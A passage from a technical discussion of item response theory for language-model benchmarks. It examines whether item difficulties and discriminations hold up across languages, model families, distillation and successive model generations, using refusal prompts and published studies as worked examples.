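Dhar and colleagues also provide a good example of the random-split control. To find out whether translation changes item parameters, they gave 250 maths problems in 11 languages to 102 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and fitted a separate 2PL to the responses in each language.

The difficulties of the same problems had an average rank correlation of 0.48 between languages. For discriminations, the average was only 0.10, and no pair of languages had a correlation above 0.28. Noise seemed a possible explanation because there were only about 100 models.

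To test this, they randomly divided the 102 models into halves of 51 and calibrated each half separately in the same language. They did this three times per language, for 33 splits. The discriminations from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.61, with a range from 0.42 to 0.75. Even the lowest of these correlations was higher than the correlation between the most similar pair of languages. The calibrations compared between languages each used all 102 models, so their estimates should have been less noisy than those from the halves.

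Noise from having few models therefore can't explain the low agreement between languages. The models were the same in every language, so the low agreement is evidence that rewording an item can change its discrimination, not that changing the models can. But it does show that a cohort of about 100 models can be large enough to detect a big change.

The agreement of 0.61 is also higher than the 0.36 in the selection example. Items chosen for high discrimination in one half would keep roughly 61% of their apparent advantage in the other half. The 0.61 is not directly comparable with the results on AdvBench and HarmBench, because it measures agreement in the ranking of all 250 problems, while those results measure the loss among the top 25. Maths problems may also split models more evenly than harmful requests that nearly all models refuse, which would make their discriminations easier to estimate.

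Dhar and colleagues also tested individual problems for changes in difficulty. For each language, they used the 63 problems with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to link the scale to English. They then compared each remaining problem's shift with its standard error, and corrected for the number of tests. On average, 48% of these problems were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. They did not test discriminations this way, because they had no set of problems with stable discriminations to use as anchors.

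They also checked how well half of the items could rank models that the calibration had not included. These results compare selection within a single language, using the 2PL's estimates. The first row is for the maths problems and the second for a translated version of MMLU, and the entries are median rank correlations with the full set of items:

| Benchmark | Random items | Selected by difficulty only | Selected by difficulty and discrimination |
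|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual GSM | about 0.96 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Global MMLU | about 0.70 | 0.932 | 0.831 |

Using the estimated discriminations made the selection worse on both benchmarks, and no better than chance on the maths problems. Noise is probably only part of the reason. On Global MMLU, using discriminations lowered the correlation from 0.932 to 0.878 even for the models in the calibration, which accounts for about half of the gap. The items with the highest discriminations may have covered too little of what the full test measures. The correlation fell further, to 0.831, on models outside the calibration, as one would expect if items were selected partly on errors in their estimated discriminations.

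## Whether models from the same developer distort the parameters

Calibration programs treat models' responses to a prompt as independent of one another once trait levels are accounted for. The team's 60 models are unlikely to meet this condition. Several may be sizes or versions of Meta's Llama, including variants fine-tuned by other groups. Models in such a family share a developer, a base model or much of their training data, so two of them may refuse the same prompt because they learned from the same examples, even if neither is strict in general.

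A defender of invariance can argue that models from the same developer only make the estimates noisier. On the cohort-relative view, the mix of model families partly determines what the parameters are. Both views have some merit. Related models add less evidence than their number suggests, so the estimates are noisier than that number implies, but they can also make an item look discriminating when it mainly separates one family from the rest.

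### How much evidence relatives add

Survey statisticians have a rule for samples that contain relatives. If n respondents come in equal families of size m, and members of the same family correlate at ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. When ρ is 0, everyone counts in full. When ρ is 1, each family counts as one respondent. With ρ = 0.5, 192 models in families of 16 count as 192/8.5, or about 23. Real families are unequal (36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed came from Alibaba), and the largest ones lower the effective number most.

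The rule is only a guide here because item parameters aren't averages, and it suits difficulties better than discriminations. If a whole family refuses a prompt unusually often, the prompt's estimated difficulty goes down. Its discrimination depends on the contrast between strict and lax models, and a family that contains both raises both ends of the curve, so the slope changes less. For the slope of a regression line, the divisor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρr, where r is the correlation between relatives' trait levels. If the team's models formed ten families of six, with ρ and r both at 0.5, the standard error of a typical difficulty would rise from 0.28 to about 0.52, and that of a typical discrimination from 0.34 to about 0.51.

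A realistic value for ρ is hard to find. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the rule to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Larger panels hardly help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges on similar tasks. The same panels counted as 4.2 to 6.5 judges when measured by the variety of their errors, so the effective number depends heavily on what one wants to estimate.

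These figures are too pessimistic for calibration. Some questions are hard for every model, so all the models err together, and this shared error is captured in IRT by the question's difficulty. Only the extra correlation between related models matters. In Kohli's data, the errors of related models correlated only 0.047 more than those of unrelated models, and on a second benchmark, RewardBench, 0.109 more. After subtracting the correlation that all the models share, these differences correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.08 and 0.19. The 192 models in families of 16 would then count as about 89 or 49 independent models, not 23. But the panel contained only two pairs of related models, one from OpenAI and one from the Llama family, so these values of ρ are little more than guesses.

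### When one family creates the slope

Suppose that 20 of the team's 60 models belong to one family, F, and are all strict (θ = 1). The other 40 come from other developers, and 20 of them are lax (θ = −1) and 20 are strict. One prompt asks how to pick a lock. Outside F, 8 of the lax models and 12 of the strict ones refuse it. F's developer has trained its models to refuse anything about locks, and 19 of the 20 refuse this prompt.

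With two trait levels, the discrimination is the difference in log-odds divided by the distance of two units between them. The last row of the table shows what happens if F's developer had instead trained its models to help with locks, so that only 2 of the 20 refuse:

| Cohort | Refusals at θ = −1 | Refusals at θ = 1 | Discrimination | Peak information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without F | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
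| With F, trained to refuse | 8 of 20 | 31 of 40 | 0.82 | 0.168 |
| With F, trained to help | 8 of 20 | 14 of 40 | −0.11 | 0.003 |

Adding F doubles the prompt's discrimination and quadruples its peak information, even though the other 40 models respond as before. If F had the opposite house style, the prompt would look useless.

The omitted-trait argument applies here too, with membership of F as the omitted trait, so a bigger cohort with the same share of F wouldn't correct the distortion. In a cohort of many small families, house styles would tend to cancel out, leaving the noise that the effective number describes. The team's method of choosing prompts worsens the distortion because it selects for steep slopes, and so favours prompts on which a large family's house style happens to agree with the family's general strictness.

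The analyst can add a term to the prompt's equation that raises or lowers the log-odds for models in family F. In this example, adding the term brings the discrimination back to 0.41. But with ten families and 100 prompts, the analyst would need 900 such terms, and the team has only 6,000 responses to estimate them from.

### Errors that cross developers' boundaries

Grouping models by developer assumes that developers' names mark the real families. The evidence on shared errors suggests that they do so only partly.

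*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly. The average was 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33%. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. Strong models from different developers therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so a cohort of only the best models may behave much like models from a single family.

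Unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer because some wrong options are plausible. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports one question on which all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong options, and in such a case the answer key may be wrong. Calibration also records only whether each model answered correctly, not which option it chose. But the agreement between some pairs is hard to explain without a hidden connection. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published relationship between them.

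Kohli also found that the three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies, with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. In forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because any sensible forecaster makes a large error when an unlikely event happens.

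Models from rival developers can derive from the same model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

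Grouped by developer, these Qwen models belong to Alibaba's family, but some of what they learned came from OpenAI. If the teacher's answers included refusals, the student may also have picked up some of OpenAI's refusal habits. How common this is is disputed. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The team's cohort may therefore contain fewer independent models than the number of developers would imply.

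### Which items favour which models

A different approach lets the responses show which models resemble each other. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, added one term to the Rasch model:

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ + β − distance

Here β is how easy the item is, and the distance is measured on a two-dimensional map of models and items. An item close to a model is easier for that model than its general ability would predict. The program chooses the positions that best fit the responses, without any information about which models are related or what the items are about.

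The map covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within a task, neighbouring items often shared a correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another. On an index where 0 means no grouping by correct answer and 1 means complete grouping, yes/no items scored 0.96 and items with lettered options scored 0.37.

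The cause is visible in individual models. On a logic task called Web of Lies, BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Judging by their names, both are based on Google's Gemma models, so belonging to the same family didn't give them the same habit. Two variants of the same Mistral 7B base model had almost the same total score on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but one scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points lower when it was C.

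Luo and colleagues did not sort the models by developer, so they can't tell how much of the map reflects model families. They found that models with a common base can end up with opposite habits, presumably because of later training, and that an item can favour certain models for reasons unrelated to its content. When they gave each model its own tendency for each correct answer, the index for yes/no items fell from 0.96 to 0.37. The map still improved predictions of hidden responses in a separate analysis of 100 models, so other differences remained.

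Value items that ask for agreement can have the same problem. If all the prompts in a set express the same political leaning, a model that tends to say yes will appear to share it.

### Choosing on some families and testing on another

Leaving out a model family is a direct way to test whether it affects the selection. Smola (2026) did this in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, with whole benchmarks rather than single items. Smola assembled 11 tables of public scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark or each subject within a benchmark.

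The method uses a set of training models to estimate the correlations between columns, then selects five columns. A new model runs only those five, and a linear formula predicts the rest of its scores. The selection rule, called facility location, adds one column at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the correlations between all the columns and their closest selected stand-ins. Smola measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the unselected scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the training models' average.

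In the family test, Smola removed each sufficiently large family in turn, selected the five columns without it and then predicted its scores. The table compares this with holding out models at random, for six of the 11 tables. The last column gives the average overlap between the selection made without the family and the selection made on all models, where 1 means that the two are identical:

| Scores | R², random models held out | R², a family held out | Overlap |
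|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.899 | 1.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.89 |
| Epoch AI's collection | 0.475 | 0.369 | 0.35 |
| MTEB, for text-embedding models | 0.767 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| HELM Lite | 0.719 | 0.382 | 0.94 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.663 | 0.15 |

A held-out family was harder to predict on eight of the 11 tables. On HELM Lite and MTEB the selection hardly changed, so the loss in accuracy must come mostly from the family's scores relating to each other differently than the training models' scores do. The loss also varied widely between families. Within MTEB, R² was 0.868 for one developer's models and 0.318 for another's. On the pooled leaderboards, by contrast, leaving out a family changed most of the selection but did not make the predictions worse. Many benchmarks there can substitute for each other, and the same may be true of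 the team's prompts.

Smola gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons, because the families are few and differ too much. The small loss on MMLU is probably an underestimate, because Smola identified families by model name, so fine-tuned relatives with uninformative names stayed in the training set.

Smola also used older models' scores to choose benchmarks for predicting later models' scores, with random splits of the same sizes as a control. On HELM Lite, R² was 0.718 for the later models and 0.694 in the control. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a cutoff of January 2025, the figures were 0.736 and 0.698. Part of this apparently excellent transfer is an artefact, because R² compares the prediction errors with those from guessing the older models' average. If later models score higher on everything, predicting a general rise is enough to give a high R². On Epoch AI's data, with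 a cutoff of July 2024, R² was 0.882 for the later models and 0.365 in the control.

Smola therefore repeated the comparison against the later models' own average. R² on HELM Lite fell to 0.371, which is 0.31 below the matching control. On Epoch AI's data with a January 2025 cutoff, it was −0.963, so guessing the later models' average would have been more accurate. Benchmarks chosen using the older models could show that later models were better, but on these two tables they were much less useful for telling the later models apart. On MTEB, R² was 0.734 for later models and 0.784 in the control, but the result for later models may look worse than it should because they had far fewer reported scores.

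Single prompts are probably more sensitive to families than whole benchmarks, which average over many questions. Smola did not test selection by IRT.

*M-GATE* (2026) provides some item-level evidence. To build this multilingual benchmark, its developers selected grammar items that a panel of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got wrong. This selection might be unfair to other models from those companies, so the developers rescored every model on the items they would have chosen with one company left out of the panel. With GPT-4o left out, OpenAI's models scored 0.014 lower relative to the others. With Google's panel model left out, Google's models scored 0.022 higher, which is less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04 for one model. If models from the same company made many of the same mistakes, both groups should have clearly improved. However, other panel models also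 got many of the same items wrong, which would limit the effect of removing one model.

### Testing one item for family differences

The team could check a single prompt by testing it for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in an item's response curve between groups at the same trait level. The test first uses anchor items to put F and the other models on one scale.

The team then fits the lock-picking prompt twice, once with a single curve for all models and once with separate curves for F and the rest. If the separate curves fit much better than chance would explain, the prompt shows DIF. At θ = 1, the test would compare F's refusal rate of 95% with the 60% rate of equally strict models from other developers. Comparing raw refusal rates would be misleading because F is also stricter than average.

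The test has little power when families are small. For a typical prompt with a = 1, and a family of six models in a cohort of 60, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 0.93. The test would detect a true difference of one unit at the 5% level only about 19% of the time. Correcting for testing all 100 prompts would lower that to about 1%. With 16 relatives in a cohort of 192, the test would still detect the difference only about 42% of the time without the correction. These figures assume that models in a family are independent of each other. Near copies would add less information, so the power would be even lower.

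Differences in discrimination are even harder to detect, because models from the same family often have similar trait levels, leaving little range over which to measure a slope. Combining several families into one group would increase the numbers but mix different house styles. Dhar and colleagues could detect so many shifts between languages partly because they had 102 models on each side. There seems to be no comparable test between model families, and a small test that found no differences would be weak evidence that the families behave alike.

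The test's result also depends on the choice of anchors. If a house style shifts every prompt equally, it will only make F look stricter, which is often the right conclusion. But if it affects most of the anchors and not the suspect prompt, the test will flag the suspect prompt even though that prompt works normally.

### Families as part of the population

The models people use come in families, so a difference between families is not necessarily an error. A company choosing between F and a rival may want prompts that F's models refuse and the rival's models answer. If most of the variation in strictness comes from developers' policies, removing every difference between families would remove most of the trait the team wants to measure.

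Whether the lock-picking prompt belongs in the test therefore depends on what the score is for. The prompt is excellent for telling F from its competitors, but it is half as good a measure of general strictness as the full calibration suggests, because for the other developers' models, refusing it is only weak evidence of how they treat the remaining prompts.

An appeal to the real population of models also needs a definition of that population. In an unweighted calibration, a developer that releases 20 variants gets 20 rows in the response matrix regardless of how many people use them, so each family's weight depends on how many of its models were available. Giving each family equal weight would suit a question about developers, while weighting models by their use would suit a question about what users encounter. These two weightings can produce different discriminations from the same responses.

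The team can at least check how much its choice of prompts depends on any one family by recalibrating without each large family in turn. Prompts whose discrimination stays high every time are better candidates for a general test of strictness. A prompt whose discrimination drops from 0.82 to 0.41 without family F could go into a separate set for comparing developers. Some drops will be due to chance, so the team should also remove random groups of as many models and see how much the discriminations change.

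## Whether new model generations change the items or only outgrow them

Suppose the team's 20 prompts separated this year's 60 models well, but next year's models refuse nearly all of them. On the cohort-relative view, the prompts' discriminations may have dropped. A defender of invariance can reply that the response curves have not changed and the new models are simply stricter. Either way, the prompts no longer separate the models well, but the remedies differ. If the models have only outgrown the prompts, the team can keep its scale and add harder prompts. If the curves have changed, the old parameters are wrong for the new models, and so are any trait estimates based on those parameters.

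### Losing information without changing

The steep prompt with a = 2 and b = 0 provides information of 1.00 about a model at θ = 0 but only 0.07 about one at θ = 2. If a new generation moves from 0 to 2, the prompt loses 93% of its information although neither parameter has changed. The team would need 14 such prompts to learn as much about a new model as it used to learn about an old one from a single prompt.

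This is consistent with the view that parameters belong to the item, which only requires the curve to stay in place. But the selected set is still useless, and choosing prompts by information makes this more likely because it favours steep prompts near the first cohort's trait levels. A prompt with a = 1 and b = 0 would lose only 58% of its information over the same two units, and would then be more informative than the steeper prompt.

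Outgrown prompts are also hard to recalibrate, which makes it hard to tell whether their curves have moved too. Suppose next year's 60 models have a mean trait level of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, only one or two would comply with the steep prompt. Even if the team knew every model's trait level, the new discrimination estimate would have a standard error of about 1.7 for a true value of 2, so an estimate of 0.5 would be no reason to think the prompt had changed.

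New generations usually include small models too, and some of these may still have trait levels at which the old prompts are informative. Those models are the most useful for testing whether the items have changed, because the team can compare them with older models that are equally strict.

### How a response curve can change

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat the two processes as separate factors in a theoretical model of how benchmarks wear out. If b is an item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models, the item's power to separate those models is

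φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ has a single peak where b equals c, so an item loses power as the best models move past it. The number z measures exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high if the item or a close variant is in the training data, or if developers have optimised their models against it.

Exposure can raise discrimination, although this formula implies that it always lowers it. Suppose an exam question has a = 2 and b = 0, and half of the new models have memorised the answer. The success rate rises from 0.12 to 0.56 at θ = −1 and from 0.88 to 0.94 at θ = 1. In log-odds, the line through those two points has a slope of 1.26 and crosses zero at −1.19, so the question looks both easier and less discriminating. If half of the models at θ = 1 had memorised the answer but none at θ = −1 had, the slope would be 2.38, and the question would look more discriminating than before.

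Developers can also train against the behaviour an item tests. Suppose new safety training raises the log-odds of refusing the steep prompt by 3 and has no effect on other prompts. The prompt's difficulty falls from 0 to −1.5, and its discrimination stays at 2. A new model at θ = 0 now refuses it 95% of the time, the same rate as an old model at θ = 1.5. The refusal rate on this prompt alone therefore can't show whether the models' θ or the prompt's difficulty changed.

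Curves may change without any exposure if models start to solve items in a different way. The questions that are hard for a model that recalls answers will differ from those that are hard for a model that works them out step by step. The order of difficulty could then change even for questions that neither model has seen.

Some apparent changes in an item come from fitting the wrong curve. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 the same maths question 20 times each. The question asks how many reports someone staples between 8 AM and 11 PM, but the answer key wrongly gives the number for 8 AM to 11 AM. The smallest model matched the key 6 times out of 20 and the second smallest 19 times. The three largest gave the correct answer every time and so scored zero. This question would look highly discriminating in a calibration on small models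 and worthless in one on large models. Its curve may be stable, but it rises and then falls, and each group of models covers only part of it.

The team can also create a change itself by altering how it prompts or scores the models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) once used a Chinese character as a placeholder in the instructions for a multiple-choice test. One model copied the placeholder's script, answering in Chinese characters instead of A to D, and scored 58.2% instead of 83.9%. Another model lost only 17 of 60,389 responses to the same mistake. Because the effect differed so much between models, it could easily be mistaken for a difference in the items' response curves.

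### Telling the two apart with anchor items

Linking separates the two explanations by using other prompts to measure how far the models have moved. Suppose three anchor prompts had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in the old calibration and a suspect prompt had a difficulty of 0. Both cohorts have a standard deviation of 1, and the team standardises each calibration separately. Here are three possible results of the new one:

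| | Only the models changed | The suspect prompt also changed | The anchors changed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rise in average strictness | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New difficulties of the anchors | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
| New difficulty of the suspect prompt | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Suspect prompt after linking | 0 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The anchors' difficulties have all dropped by 1.5, so linking adds 1.5 to every new difficulty. If only the models changed, the suspect prompt's difficulty returns to 0 after linking, and the team can conclude that the models have outgrown it. If developers trained against that prompt, its difficulty after linking is −1.5.

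In the last column, every anchor has become one unit easier for the new models, perhaps because all three are well-known public prompts. The team would conclude that the models are 1.5 units stricter, when the true figure is 0.5, and that the suspect prompt, the only one that hasn't changed, has become one unit harder.

Testers try to exclude bad anchors by choosing anchors in rounds, a procedure called purification. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies it to differences between model families. It starts with all items as anchors, measures how much each item favours particular families, keeps the least affected items and repeats this three times. It chooses the anchors using models from half of the developers and scores models from the other half, so a model's responses don't influence the choice of anchors used to score it. The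 study uses these anchors to score models rather than to link scales, but the same procedure could select anchors for linking.

Purification works only if most anchors are sound. Suppose that two of ten anchors have become 1.5 units easier. Linking by the average overestimates the models' improvement by 0.3 units, so the eight sound anchors seem 0.3 units harder and the two bad ones 1.2 units easier. The team can then spot the bad ones and drop them. But if six of the ten have become 1.5 units easier, the four sound anchors seem 0.9 units harder and the six bad ones only 0.6 units easier, so the team would drop the sound ones.

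Another check is to choose the anchors again with a method that needs no IRT scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chose its anchors by comparing items' fitted parameters between languages, then checked them against two methods that compare respondents with the same total score. Its ranking of items by how much they differed between languages correlated only modestly with the rankings from those methods (0.36 and 0.24). One of the two methods gave no result for about a third of the item-language pairs because too few responses were left to compare. This check also can't detect a change that affects most items, since the total score would change with them.

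Unpublished anchors are less likely to have entered training data, so Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of items. Most of the problems in the frozen bank of *GIM* are public and lack this protection. Secrecy wouldn't help if developers trained on the general behaviour, because that would affect private and public prompts alike. The anchors also have to include some hard prompts, because the team can't estimate the difficulty of a prompt that every new model refuses.

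### A difficulty band that lasted six weeks

Huang and colleagues measured how quickly models can outgrow a set of items. They gave 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan to seven open-weight models and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. When they fixed this selection on 24 August 2026, scores on it ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. Of the 108 models on their leaderboard by 14 October, only 29 scored within that range and 22 scored above it. The best model reached 91.6%, missing only about 140 questions.

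This result probably overstates the effect of time, because it reflects a wider choice of models as well as newer ones. Google's closed Gemini models took the top three places, but the calibration used only open-weight models. Some of the 22 models above the band may also have existed already in August.

Huang and colleagues distinguish how long a stated score band stays accurate, about six weeks in this case, from how long the questions keep separating models. They consider the second period long because leaderboard scores still span 91 points, or 66 among models that follow the answer format. But these ranges include many small models, and the 22 strongest models are within 17 points of each other.

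They conclude that the selection still ranks models correctly. To test this, they chose questions using all but one of the calibration models and then scored the one left out. They report that the chosen questions always ranked the models in the same order as the full set, but two models 0.8 points apart on the full set changed places, though by only 0.2 points. This test involved only the August models, so the better evidence for later models is a comparison with the same group's benchmark of national exam questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 across 107 models and at 0.89 among the 20 best on the exam questions, so the everyday questions still seem to rank strong models sensibly.

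None of these figures is an item parameter. Scores would rise if the item curves stayed the same and models got stronger, but they would also rise if the questions had leaked. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) similarly reports that a substantial proportion of items in MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder than MMLU, are now very easy for current models. This could happen with or without a change in the items' curves.

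### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

If one trait drives the responses and every response curve rises with that trait, a stronger model has a higher expected score on any set of items, whatever their difficulties and discriminations. Even if all the parameters changed between generations, the ranking of models by score would still be right apart from noise.

The translated maths problems of Dhar and colleagues illustrate how model rankings can hide large differences in item parameters. The problems' parameters, especially their discriminations, agreed poorly between languages. But when Dhar and colleagues chose half of the problems using parameters from one language and tested them in another, the ranking of held-out models correlated at about 0.95 to 0.96 with the ranking on all the problems. On the translated MMLU questions, the same test gave correlations of 0.88 with a Rasch calibration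 and 0.78 with a 2PL.

Hu and colleagues tested whether questions chosen using one generation of a developer's models transfer to the next. Their method, BSDProbe, orders models by overall accuracy and records how often each gets a question right in 20 attempts. It favours questions on which success rises sharply and reliably from one model to the next. They used six Qwen2.5 models to choose sets of 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, then tested the sets on six Qwen3 models. The two groups had similar ranges of MMLU scores, 33% to 84% for Qwen2.5 and 41% to 85% for Qwen3. The newer models had therefore not simply outgrown the questions, so this is a better test than most of whether the curves changed.

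Hu and colleagues measured how well the chosen questions separated models by adding up the gains in accuracy from each model to the next on those questions, then dividing by the total of the gaps on the full benchmark. Questions chosen on Qwen2.5 scored above 1 on all six benchmarks when tested on Qwen3, so they separated the newer models better than the full benchmarks did. Questions chosen on Qwen3 and tested on Qwen2.5 also scored above 1 on all six.

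The advantage can shrink considerably when questions are chosen on one set of models and tested on another. On the science benchmark GPQA, questions chosen on Qwen3 had a separation of 2.90 when tested on Qwen3, while questions chosen on a mix of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models had 1.53. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the separation fell from 6.06 to 3.28. Some of this loss is probably selection bias, since the higher figures come from choosing and testing questions on the same models.

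Rankings carried over almost perfectly on some benchmarks, but not on the maths benchmark MATH, where agreement between the ranking on the Qwen2.5 questions and the full ranking of the Qwen3 models fell to 0.753 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. This drop does not clearly show a failure, because six models form only 15 pairs, and two of those pairs differ by 0.14 points or less on the full benchmark. Reversing those two pairs alone would lower tau from 1 to 0.73. A set of 100 questions can't reliably rank models this close, even if the response curves are identical in both generations.

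In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a method that predicts a model's missing scores from a few known ones. The method uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual items. They tested it on 27 models, training it for each one only on models released before it. The typical error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

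The last of these figures makes the predictions look too accurate, because it counts each known score as an error of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten of them are known, the median error is the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. The results still suggest that relationships between benchmarks carry over usefully to new models. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of models from three known scores each, training on the middle third gave significantly smaller errors than training on the oldest third. Smola's splits by release date also showed that older models can be a poor guide to the differences between newer ones. Neither result shows whether the items changed or the newer models had simply moved into a different range.

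### Getting information about models that have outgrown the items

If the old parameters still hold, the team can extend its scale with harder items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents a system for this called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It uses a panel of nine models to calibrate Rasch difficulties for items that test refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following constrained instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Its main assumption is that the models it later tests will have trait levels within the panel's range.

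The assumption often failed. Wang and colleagues tested five models from families outside the panel on all four traits, and seven of the 20 results fell outside the panel's range. When a result falls outside that range, the system searches for combinations of requests and complications that the new model passes about half the time. The panel then answers these new items, which places the items on the old scale.

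The largest gap was on refusing harmful requests, where the panel ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B was estimated at 3.60 on the existing items and 3.28 after Wang and colleagues added 47 new ones. This correction relies on a long extrapolation. Under the Rasch model, the strongest panel model would refuse a request with a difficulty of 3.28 only about 4 times in 40 attempts, and the weakest less than once. The new difficulties depend on these rare refusals and on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape so far from its centre. The old items' difficulties stay fixed, so extending the scale also assumes that the existing scale is still valid.

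The team can also try to get more information from the old items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions and tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all passed. Pass-fail scores on such items provide almost no information about strong models. The study therefore had language-model judges compare two models at a time, using the full transcripts of their correct solutions, including the reasoning and any use of tools. It then used earlier models of known capability to convert these comparisons into predictions of each new model's capability on harder items.

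The table gives the average squared error for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline predicts that every new model has the average capability of the earlier ones:

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

An error of 0.26 means a typical miss of about half a unit on the trait scale, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Responses to an item can therefore differ in useful ways even when the item is uninformative under pass-fail scoring. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores that new models tend to be stronger, but three other ways of using the transcripts, including scoring them one at a time, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. On a test that also accounted for the predictions' uncertainty, pairwise judging clearly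 beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

In maths, judging based on models from late 2024 failed badly when the way models solved problems changed. Its error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from early 2025 but 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models, which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding their reasoning text only reduced the error to 3.37, so longer transcripts don't fully explain it. The relationship between how a solution looked and how capable the model that wrote it was had changed. Pass-fail response curves may have changed too, but the study couldn't detect this because it kept each item's difficulty fixed across half-years when it measured the models' true capability.

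### Measurements of the parameters themselves

Few studies compare item parameters before and after the cohort of models changes, and in those that do, the change is small. *RIDE* (2025), which uses IRT to create harder maths problems, calibrated 2,000 problems on 35 models and again after adding two weaker ones. The two difficulty rankings had a correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places, and adding five models instead of two also made little difference. But the original 35 models still supplied at least seven eighths of the responses, so the calibrations would agree closely even if the difficulty ranking for the new models alone were quite different.

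Wang and colleagues removed one panel model at a time and recalibrated the items on the remaining eight. The order of the item difficulties barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.978 on every trait. Depending on the trait, the typical item moved by 0.08 to 0.12 units, and one item in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52 units. To check whether noise could explain these shifts, they simulated responses from the fitted Rasch model and repeated the procedure. The real shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones.

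This is direct evidence that a change of models can shift item difficulties, including those of refusal items, by more than sampling error. Invariance could still hold in the 2PL, because if the items differ in discrimination, the Rasch model is wrong for them and its difficulties will shift with the panel even if every item's true a and b are fixed. The shifts also had little effect on the models' estimated traits, which moved by at most 0.082 units.

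Hu and colleagues provide the closest item-level comparison of two generations, although they didn't estimate IRT parameters. They flagged questions on which success fell from a weaker model to a stronger one by more than chance would easily explain. A 2PL curve with positive discrimination can't describe such a question:

| Benchmark | Flagged on Qwen2.5 | Flagged on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.8% | 31.8% |
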